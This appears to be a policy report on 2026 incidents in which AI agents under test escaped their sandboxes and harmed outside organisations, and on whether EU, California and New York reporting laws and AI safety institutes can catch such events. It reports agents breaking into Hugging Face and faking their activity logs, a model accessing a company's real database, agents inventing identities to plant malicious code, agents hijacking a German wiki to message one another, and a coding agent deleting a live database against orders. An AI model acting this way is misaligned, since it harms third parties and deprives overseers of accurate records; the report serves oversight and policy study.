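OpenAI's contacts with other governments are harder to date. A spokesperson told Bloomberg, without giving dates, that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On 10 August, John Lindsay of OpenAI told a California Assembly hearing that the company had begun to share lessons about safe testing with the American and British institutes, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly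 Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He did not say whether the institutes had heard of the breach before the public did.

### Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It started on 23 July, found suspicious runs the same day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. The earliest dated from April. In the most serious, Claude gained access to a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data.

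Anthropic set out to notify the three affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. It reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic's public account does not mention telling any government, so the official's remark on 31 July is the only dated evidence that the company did.

Anthropic missed the breaches for so long partly because its monitoring was limited. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, explains that the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally made only automated checks of a sample of transcripts afterwards. A wider search over the summer found more cases in which models had exploited misconfigured test environments. None of these led to a break-in elsewhere, so the company would not have had to report them to a government under a law that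 covers only incidents causing actual harm.

The company's explanation also changed within a month. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developer intends. By the end of August, it described them as both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. It said the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. An authority that received only a first report would have had the July explanation.

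Meta has disclosed much less. It announced on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Shepparton News reports that the technology publication The Information had already covered the case from its own sources and identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* says that Meta did not name the victim, identify the systems or say whether the model had exposed any data.

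Irregular, an outside testing company, ran the tests in both the Anthropic and Meta cases. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular began its own investigation. Irregular may have alerted Meta as a result, but neither company's public statements establish this.

### A breach during a government test

AISI caused an incident of its own in the same month. From 25 to 28 July, during a hacking test with open internet access, some agents acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the worst of them tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

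AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. It published its account a week later, after notifying GitHub, which hosted the project. Because AISI held all the records, it could report that agents acted outside their instructions in 10 of 122 runs, and that 17 of the 19 actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

Even so, the agents' unsanctioned activity spanned three days before anybody at AISI knew. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch that test live, and caught the activity through its general security checks. Full access to the logs made the investigation quick and precise, but did not ensure that anybody was reading them at the time.

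### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and left about 18,000 posts there over two months, mostly messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, although its leaders had known about it for weeks.

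Thomas Regnier, the Commission spokesman, later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. "Incident reports are not just a tick-box," he said, and he asked companies to be precise about the measures they planned to take. He would not say when the report had arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires.

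Neither side has said which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, but the Code's deadlines depend on the type of harm. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. OpenAI may have concluded that the law applied anyway, or may have filed the report as a precaution after the case became public.

### What the dates show

The table lists the cases. "Not public" means neither the company nor a public body has given the date in the statements and reports described above.

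| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | When the company or institute knew | When a public body heard, and under which duty | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Law enforcement by 16 July, from the victim; Commission before 21 July, exact date not public; no duty cited | 16 July (break-in); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Spring, over two months | Outside researchers | Weeks before 5 September; exact date not public | Commission, date not public; EU incident report, exact obligation not public | Early September |
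| Anthropic: three organisations | From April; exact dates not public | Anthropic | 23–24 July | Commission before 30 July, exact date not public; no duty cited | 30 July |
| Meta: unnamed company | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | 5 August |
| AISI: software project and others | 25–28 July | AISI | 28 July | AISI is a public body | 4 August |

In Anthropic's case, closer monitoring would have saved far more time than a shorter reporting deadline, because nearly all of the delay came before the company discovered the breaches. Anthropic took at least twelve weeks to discover the first breach, which happened in April, and then six days to announce it. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied from 24 July, the state would have received a report on 27 July, three days before the public but still about three months after the first victim lost control of its data.

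The German wiki case is different because OpenAI's leaders knew about it for weeks before they said anything publicly. A reporting deadline could have made a difference there, if the law covered incidents with no demonstrated harm.

Victims did not reliably notice the breaches. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team, caught the intruder. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, so they could not have complained to the police or a regulator.

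Public disclosure also led to the discovery of cases that a confidential report would probably have left hidden. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin its review two days later. If OpenAI had instead sent a report to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the public records exemption would have kept it from Anthropic. Cal OES could have warned other developers, but SB 53 does not require it to.

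For the same reason, a developer that has disclosed no breach may still have had one. In July, KQED reported that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers had revealed no similar event, but cautioned that this did not mean none had occurred. Meta announced its breach soon afterwards.

### Do reporting duties reach a model in testing?

All these breaches happened during testing or other internal work, so the EU AI Act's exemption for research before release may apply. The exemption would most easily cover the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never released it, as The Next Web points out.

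The exemption less clearly covers the other models. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the Hugging Face break-in and was available to customers. Anthropic's incidents involved an internal research model and two models it has sold, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. A company could argue that a test version without the usual safeguards is not the product it put on the market. The Commission could reply that the underlying model is the same and that removing the safeguards increases the risk. The argument would also depend on whether each breach came before or after the model's release, which is unclear from Anthropic's account.

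Whether a model has been released matters less under SB 53, which explicitly calls for reports on internal use. The dispute in California is about the kind of harm involved. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that OpenAI's incident "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that reached the same conclusion.

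Most of the act's text supports Cal OES's position. The breaches caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so they fall outside the categories that depend on harm. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that a loss of control had to threaten 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The text requires only that the loss of control injure someone, but the Hugging Face break-in would not qualify under either standard.

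KQED gives another reason, that the act expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. This is less convincing, because the exclusion appears only in the category for models that deceive their developer. It covers only tests designed to provoke such deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

SB 53 arguably still covered the break-in. According to Mission Local, an independent report by the evaluator METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. If they did this to mislead OpenAI's staff, they may have deceived their developer to undermine its monitoring, outside a test for deception. This category of incident does not require an injury. California would still have to show that the prototype exceeded the computation threshold and that its conduct revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The second would be harder to show, since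 OpenAI could say that the agents were only trying to cheat in a test.

OpenAI has avoided taking a position. When Bauer-Kahan raised the law at the hearing, Lindsay replied that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings. He said the answer depends partly on whether a model is still pursuing the objective it was given and whether people could contain it. He declined to classify the incident until the company finished investigating.

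Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the hearing that one of the three models in the company's case was not a frontier model, which would put it outside SB 53's reporting duty. Guru asked whether the threshold should be lower.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the OpenAI incident. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing for events such as break-ins, according to Fortune (2026).

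### What Cal OES has said about reports

Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had come in through the state's portal. Without saying yes or no, he answered that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and that OpenAI's had not met the threshold. Earlier in the hearing, he had said that the incidents came to light through voluntary public disclosure, not a legal duty.

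The European Commission therefore had private notice of breaches by two Californian companies, while there is no public evidence that California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) did. The companies may have told the state informally. They also had more reason to speak to the Commission, whose enforcement powers began on 2 August.

After the breaches, Cal OES briefed developers on their duties under SB 53, more than seven months after the act took effect. It also began writing procedures for handling reports of extreme AI incidents. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more useful to the state than anything it would receive under the act. OpenAI's technical report supports her view, since it contains a day-by-day chronology that the state's short reporting form does not require.

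### Official inquiries

Several authorities have since tried to learn more. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation into the OpenAI break-in. Fifteen Republican attorneys general from other states, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, formally demanded that OpenAI preserve its evidence, according to Park at the news site Forkast. The demand would make it riskier for OpenAI to delete records that they might later seek in court, but it does not give them those records.

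Mission Local reports that members of Congress have also asked OpenAI for key records, with little success. In a letter to Meta dated 7 August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) requested a time-stamped chronology, complete transcripts and the name of any federal agency that Meta had notified. She set a deadline of 7 September. Answers to her questions would fill most of the gaps in Meta's row of the table, but a letter from one senator cannot compel Meta to answer.

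The independent review of the Hugging Face case does not establish when OpenAI should have acted. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, access only to material from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI staff had seen irregular activity in May. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and repaired the failures. Bonta and the European Commission are not bound by that agreement and can demand documents, including any that show who at OpenAI understood the warning in May and why the tests continued.

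## How many known incidents would the reporting rules catch?

California's Office of Emergency Services decided that the Hugging Face break-in fell below its reporting threshold, and most other known AI incidents probably would too. No one has reliably counted how many recorded incidents meet the legal definitions, but several studies come close. They suggest that companies seldom disclose the failures that journalists and volunteers record. Across five very different test cases, European law would probably require one report and perhaps a second, while California and New York law would require none.

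### What the studies measured

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) compared incidents with specific provisions of law. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept the 1,123 from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the governance of deployed systems. They then removed 555 cases of deliberate misuse or pure misinformation, and 88 others that involved matters such as scams or copyright. Their results cover the remaining 480 incidents, so they don't apply to fraud or hacking.

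Software searched the news reports and database fields for signs that a company had met each provision. Words such as "recall" or "shutdown" counted as evidence that the company had withdrawn the system. The provisions came from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection regulation and a voluntary risk framework published by NIST.

| Provision | Result |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72: monitor a high-risk system after release | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
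| EU AI Act, Article 73: report a serious incident | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents to which the study applied it |
| NIST framework: monitor risks continuously | Evidence in 9.4% |
| NIST framework: withdraw a failing system | Evidence in 57.5% |
| Data protection regulation: assess the impact beforehand | Evidence in 0.4% |

These figures measure what became public, not how often a company broke the law. Article 73 did not apply until August 2026 at the earliest, so none of these companies had to file such a report when the incidents happened. Even when a reporting law is in force, a company could report confidentially without any press coverage. The 77.1 per cent is also a share of all 480 incidents, although Article 72 covers only high-risk systems.

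Keyword searches are a crude way to apply a legal test that experts find difficult. In a pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently assigned ten incidents to the EU AI Act's risk levels. Their agreement score was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Four of the eight language models tested on the same task initially did worse than chance.

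Mumtaz and colleagues found that companies seemed to comply with Article 72 in 87.5 per cent of the incidents they detected themselves, but in only 5.3 per cent of those that outsiders detected. This comparison is partly circular, because they treated the way an incident came to light as evidence of monitoring. A more informative result is that companies' own monitoring detected just 24 of the 480 incidents. That figure probably understates the share of all failures that companies detect, since a company that catches a problem early may fix it before anyone can add it to a database.

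A duty that was in force throughout gives a fairer test. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents and 18,229 filings by 328 companies, and used language models to sort both into 24 types of risk. In half of the 1,901 incidents with filings from before and after the event, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing.

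Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. Alphabet had warned of harmful chatbot output in its filings before its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The filings did not mention the kind of harm that independent Turkish news sites suffered in the same month, when changes to Google's search engine cut their traffic by 60 to 80 per cent.

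The test was generous because it counted a broad warning about AI as disclosure, and almost half of the valid matches relied on such a warning. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents themselves. Securities law doesn't require much more, since it protects investors rather than the people an AI system harms.

Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm shows how few cases of some harms are recorded, though it did not test incidents against legal duties. They estimate that there were 4 million harmful conversations in 2025, but a language model found just 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database. Six of these concerned individual people, and the others were safety tests or general warnings. The search was a single run by a small model, so the count of 12 may be slightly wrong, but no plausible correction would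 close the gap. Mengesha and colleagues also judge that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out "many harms that any common-sense reading would consider serious".

The question is hard to answer partly because nobody has settled what to count. Sidhu and colleagues, who reviewed the rules and databases instead of individual cases, found that definitions, categories and report forms differ too much for analysts to combine the data easily. They identified the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting as the most significant gap. It is also unclear whether a fault that recurs in a thousand deployments is one incident or a thousand. Under a law that counts the dead and injured in "a single incident", the answer could decide whether a developer has to report.

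### Five cases under three laws

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested ten real incidents against its own eight criteria for when one country should alert others. Five incidents qualified for international coordination, two qualified for a lesser alert, and three were discarded. The test below applies the same method to the three actual laws. It assumes that each incident happened in January 2027, when all three laws are in force, and affected people in the EU, California and New York. The incidents differ in kind and are not a random sample, so the results do not show what percentage of all incidents the laws would catch.

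In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denied causing his death. Because European law also covers indirect harm, OpenAI would probably have to report the death even while contesting the claim in court. In California and New York, a single death is reportable only if it results from interference with the model's weights or a loss of control, and a chatbot's replies to a user are hard to describe as either.

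**Large-scale fraud.** In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies under false identities. European law covers "serious harm to property", but it sets no monetary threshold and does not specify whether salaries paid by many employers count together as one serious incident. The state laws would not apply, because people directed the fraud.

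**A failure in a downstream product.** In July 2025, Replit's coding agent, which runs on other developers' models, deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The customer recovered the data, so there was probably no serious harm to report. If the loss had been permanent, the developer of the underlying model might have had to report it in Europe, but only if somebody had told the developer about it.

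**Misuse of an open-weight model.** That same month, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that it linked to Russian military intelligence. The malware used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model, through Hugging Face, to generate commands for finding and copying files. A rough calculation from the model's size and training data suggests that training it took about 5 × 10^24 operations, half the European threshold and a twentieth of the American one. Alibaba would have had no duty to report under any of the three laws and no log of the requests.

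Security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in less than three minutes. According to Gomez and colleagues, the researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which let software act on behalf of an account. An attacker could have taken over agents on a large scale. The incident was one of the two that met Gomez and colleagues' criteria for an alert, but the AI laws would not require a report because no such takeover occurred. European data protection law might still require Moltbook to report the exposed addresses.

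New York copied California's definitions almost word for word, so the table treats the two states together.

| Case | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot linked to a death | Probably yes: indirect contribution to a death is enough | No: one death, without interference with the weights or loss of control |
| Fraud with false identities | Unclear: the Act sets no amount for serious harm to property | No: people directed the fraud, and nothing suggests a loss above $1 billion |
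| Replit's deleted database | Probably no: the customer recovered the data | No: no injury, and damage far below the threshold |
| Malware that used Qwen | No: the model is probably below the computation threshold | No: the model is below the threshold, and hackers directed the attack |
| Moltbook's exposed database | No: the most serious harm was only possible | No: no injury, and no model deceived its developer |

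### Why the laws miss so much

California lawmakers chose the high threshold. Late amendments narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the state's own advisers, had suggested other ways to set a threshold, such as the number of users affected. Under SB 53, a break-in that exposed 10,000 people's therapy notes and left many of them distressed would not qualify, because nobody was physically hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

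Financial regulation shows that a law can be precise without being so restrictive. Gomez and colleagues point out that the EU's rules on computer failures at financial companies use measures such as 100,000 affected clients, an outage of more than 24 hours, or effects in at least two member states. A bank can check these against its own records. Under the AI Act, a developer has the harder task of recognising "serious harm to a person's health" from a chat log. Many other countries' rules are vaguer still. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that most provisions name a body to report to but leave the trigger, the deadline or both undefined.

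More incidents would go unreported because of disputes over whether the AI caused the harm. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the AI. This works reasonably well when an agent deletes a database. But a person who dies by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot may also have been ill, isolated or in debt, and nobody can tell from the logs what would have happened without the chatbot. The European Code requires only a reasonable suspicion that the AI caused the harm, which makes the problem less severe. However, the company still decides whether it has such a suspicion, and its lawyers will know that a report could be used in a later trial.

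Harm spread over many separate incidents can stay below a reporting threshold however large the total becomes. Suppose a chatbot contributes to one suicide a week for two years. California would receive no report of these 104 deaths, because SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. The European rules could produce 104 separate reports, but only if the developer heard of each death and suspected a connection to the chatbot. The financial rules avoid the threshold problem by requiring companies to combine incidents with the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues give the real example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which produced sexualised images of people who had not consented, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. They rated a single image as moderately severe at most, and the millions together as severe or catastrophic.

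Developers never learn of many events. If a model helps someone make a poison, the developer may have a record of the conversation but not know that anyone was harmed, and the hospital treating the victim doesn't know about the conversation, so neither can tell that a reportable incident has occurred. Automatic monitoring misses even ordinary technical faults. A study of generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people, not monitoring software, had reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents.

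### How much older reporting systems miss

A law that requires only manufacturers to report incidents can miss those that happen elsewhere, as the history of medical devices shows. In 1984, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began requiring manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices. Two years later, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that fewer than 1 per cent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. More serious problems were less likely to be reported. Hospitals had no general duty to report until Congress imposed one in 1990. A company that sells an app built on a frontier model is in much the same position as hospitals were before 1990, since it may be the first to learn of a death and usually does not have to tell anyone.

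Near misses are similarly underrepresented in cybersecurity data. The telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly analysis of security incidents, based on data from investigators, insurers and police. Mengesha and colleagues examined its figures for the financial sector in the year to October 2024. Across the sector, 28 per cent of recorded incidents were confirmed breaches, in which data reached someone unauthorised, compared with about 87 per cent at companies with at least 1,000 employees.

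Large banks probably deal with failed attacks internally and call in outside investigators only after a breach. This is more likely than their being three times worse than everyone else at stopping intruders. If breaches actually made up 28 per cent of their incidents, as they did for everyone else, their 117 recorded breaches would imply about 420 incidents, but the data contained only about 134. Roughly two-thirds would be missing, nearly all of them failed attacks. The estimate is rough because the size of many companies in the data is unknown, but it suggests that a database of serious incidents can be fairly complete while containing hardly any near misses.

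Lowering the legal thresholds for reporting would raise public counts of AI incidents only if governments published the reports they received. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which counted 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and calls these counts severe underestimates, partly because reporting laws set high thresholds. But the AI Index takes its counts from the AI Incident Database, which relies on public sources, so reports that a government office kept confidential would not be included.

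### Should the trigger be narrow or broad?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute wants reporting rules to focus on critical incidents that involve very specific capabilities. He told Bloomberg Government (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025) that sweeping requirements would burden companies and produce information of little use. He also warned that reports could lead to lawsuits, and that this risk would make a broad law hard to pass.

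The worry about volume is reasonable. If a service handles a billion conversations a day and one in ten million is a near miss, the company would send 100 reports a day. An official reading mostly trivial reports might skim the one about an agent that had copied itself to an outside server. Aviation authorities have an easier task because they can define a near miss by the distance between two aircraft. Nobody has an equivalent measure for conversations, so a cautious company might report every answer that got past a filter.

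The case for a broad trigger is that investigators learn more from near misses than from disasters. Near misses are more common, so patterns show up sooner. The people involved are alive to explain what happened, and they have less reason to hide it because there may be no victim preparing a lawsuit. Each near miss may also have the same cause as a later disaster. The unauthorised internet use that OpenAI's staff noticed in May, before the Hugging Face break-in, was a warning of this kind.

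Aviation also shows that broad reporting depends on how authorities treat the people who report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes an EU regulation that combines mandatory and voluntary reports, requires authorities to remove identifying details, and protects people from punishment for honest mistakes. Without such protection, a broad duty to report might mainly discourage companies from looking for problems. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests protecting companies from liability when they disclose near misses.

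Caroline Jeanmaire of the Future Society, a non-profit, told Bloomberg Government that reporting should be mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures. She disagrees with Thierer about lawsuits, and argues that companies that took part and learned from the reports would have evidence that they had acted reasonably. But voluntary reports are likely to come from companies that are already careful, and a voluntary system would not have required OpenAI to mention its agents in May.

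Self-driving cars offer the best evidence that a broad reporting duty need not overwhelm a regulator. American rules require companies to report crashes that cause certain kinds of property damage, even if nobody is hurt. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 relevant reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, most of them about property damage. Using estimates of the distance driven, they found that the rate fell from about nine crashes per million miles in 2024 to about five in 2025. A law that covered only accidents with more than 50 casualties would probably have produced no reports in either year, and nobody could have learned from it that the cars were getting safer.

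The comparison supports a duty to report specific events that companies can identify without first judging their severity, such as an agent leaving its test environment. It does not justify reporting everything, because a crash is easier to recognise than a near miss with a chatbot. Judgements of severity are a weak basis for a legal trigger. When the MIT AI Risk Initiative's two reviewers rated the harm in the same ten incidents, their agreement score was only 0.31. A rule that covers only serious harm also leaves that judgement to the company, which has an interest in finding that the harm was minor.

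## Do the institutes have the staff, money and independence for the work?

Requiring companies to report near misses would achieve little if nobody in government had time to read the reports. The AI Office and AISI probably have enough people for the few reports that today's narrow laws will produce, but not for the number that a broad reporting duty could bring. CAISI is in a weaker position because its budget is small, it has no permanent director, and White House officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its assessments.

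### Staff and money

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 total at about $15 million, because the institute is also spending a $10 million federal loan over two years. It says AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

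The funding gap between the British and American institutes may widen. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million ($161 million) for AISI, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in Hürriyet Daily News, but it is unclear how many years the money covers. A bill in the US House of Representatives would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules currently allow.

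AISI had grown to over 100 technical staff by the end of the 2025–26 financial year, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT. CAISSI has not published a headcount, but Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI. If the same ratio holds for technical staff, CAISSI has about 30.

In the table, a dash means that the sources discussed so far do not give the detail, though it may be public elsewhere.

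| | CAISSI | AISI | AI Office's evaluation unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Perhaps 30 technical staff; official figure not published | Over 100 technical staff (2025–26) | 36 (August 2026) |
| Annual budget | $10 million, plus about $5 million from the loan (2026) | $80–90 million, inferred from press comparisons | — |
| Computing | Cloud servers for testing open-weight models | — | Can demand access to a developer's model |
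| Classified work | Leads unclassified tests; its agreements also allow classified ones | Works with the National Cyber Security Centre; number of cleared staff not published | — |
| Night and weekend cover | Not published | Not published | — |

Cal OES is hard to compare with these three because most of its staff and money are for fires, earthquakes and floods. It has a warning centre where people on duty day and night can alert the right official, but their job is not to judge whether a model has deceived its developer.

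Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five employees, since a year has 1,095 eight-hour shifts and one person works roughly 220 of them. That would be a sixth of CAISSI's estimated technical staff. An incident at AISI in July shows the value of such cover. Its agents began acting against outside targets on a Saturday, and its security team did not notice until Tuesday morning.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal for a larger American institute, estimates that the work would require 80 to 150 technical staff and $67 million to $155 million a year, plus at least $155 million to set up the institute. AISI's technical staff and annual budget are within these ranges, while CAISSI's are far below them. The proposal argues for expansion, so its estimates may be high.

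It also cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough to evaluate frontier models. Security is the harder problem, because some tests require the model's weights, and any site that holds them becomes a target for foreign spies. An institute without a very secure site would have to skip those tests.

AISI's greater resources seem to produce more results. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported some in confidence.

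### How many analysts would incident reports need?

Suppose a government office wants to assess each report on the day it arrives. The estimate below rests on these invented assumptions:

- An analyst spends four hours on a report, which covers reading it, asking the company for missing facts, comparing it with earlier cases and recommending what to do.
- Six hours of each eight-hour shift go to this work.
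- The office is open every day of the year, and each analyst works 220 days.
- Reports arrive at random, and the office must have enough people to keep up on 95 per cent of days.

If *N* reports arrive in a day, the office needs 4*N*/6 analysts on duty. It must employ about 1.66 times as many (365/220) to cover weekends, holidays and sickness. The "busy day" column gives the number of reports the office must be able to handle to meet the 95 per cent target.

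| Average reports a day | Basis for the number | Reports on a busy day | Analysts on duty | Analysts employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI Index's count of public incidents in 2025 (362) | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | American self-driving crash reports in 2025 (1,021) | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 100 | One near miss per ten million conversations, on a service with a billion a day | 117 | 78 | 130 |

The AI Office's unit of 36 could assign four or seven analysts to this work, although its staff must also evaluate models. Seven analysts would be nearly a quarter of CAISSI's estimated technical staff. The 130 analysts in the last row would be more than three times the size of the AI Office's unit, and they would handle reports from only one company.

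The time per report is the least certain assumption. A Californian report may be a single paragraph that takes a minute to read, but following it up may take a morning of phone calls. At one hour per report, the figure in the last row falls to 34 analysts, which is still nearly the whole of the AI Office's unit.

Investigating reports would require many more staff. If one report in ten led to 80 hours of work on a company's logs, an office receiving three reports a day would need about seven more people. At 100 reports a day, it would need about 220 more. An office receiving that many would have to use software to sort them and could investigate very few.

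### Scarce skills and the work of other agencies

An expert who designs tests for models can't necessarily investigate an incident. Log forensics, for example, means reconstructing from records what an agent did and in what order, and checking whether the records are complete. If agents have faked parts of their logs, as METR found in the Hugging Face case, an investigator has to compare those logs with records the agents could not alter, such as a host's network traffic.

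Cyber investigators have a different task: linking accounts, rented servers and payments to a person or group. The security agencies may be short of these skills too. Starks (2026), in *Air Force cyber official*, reports that the US Air Force's cyber adviser, Wanda Jones-Heath, urged the government in November to invest in digital forensics to trace attacks faster.

Much of this work belongs to other agencies anyway. A draft national plan from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2024), divides the response to a cyber incident into four tasks. In the Hugging Face case, they would work roughly as follows:

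1. **Asset response:** CISA helps Hugging Face secure its systems.
2. **Threat response:** the FBI investigates who was behind the attack and gathers evidence for a prosecution.
3. **Intelligence support:** intelligence agencies look for signs of a foreign government or a wider campaign.
4. **Affected entity response:** Hugging Face keeps its service running and informs its customers.

None of these agencies is responsible for finding out why the model broke in or whether it would do it again. An AI institute is better suited to that, but it would need the evidence that the FBI and the companies hold.

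CAISI's formal role in incidents is mostly to write guidance. According to the workshop slides by Raunak and Cihon, the administration's AI Action Plan asks NIST, including CAISI, to help bring AI into standards and response frameworks. On 20 October 2026, CAISI, CISA and the National Security Agency's AI security centre issued ten practices intended to help organisations recognise, contain and report incidents in which their agents get out of control during tests (NSA, 2026). The agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt the practices but do not require them to.

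The division of responsibilities is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which uses the administration's term "super intelligence" (SI), summarises a meeting of more than 400 people in May. It lists clarifying the duties of developers, deployers and users as future work, along with collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents.

### CAISSI's year

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. Chris Fall replaced him. In May the Commerce Department removed a section about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation.

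On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, says CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally.

Fall left the institute in July. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote that Fall had resigned, but also mentioned reports that the White House forced him out (Khanna, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been the institute's acting director since then.

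The new name followed at the end of September. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a 12 October report by The Information of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

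### Did CAISSI stop publishing?

CAISSI has continued to publish some work, although ABC News reports that it has stopped publishing its research. NIST (2026) released the assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, more than five weeks after the reported instruction. NIST's website also lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and a joint test with AISI. According to Khanna, the joint test in July found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. On 24 November CAISSI released for comment a draft guide to measuring how much a model adds to a person's abilities (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

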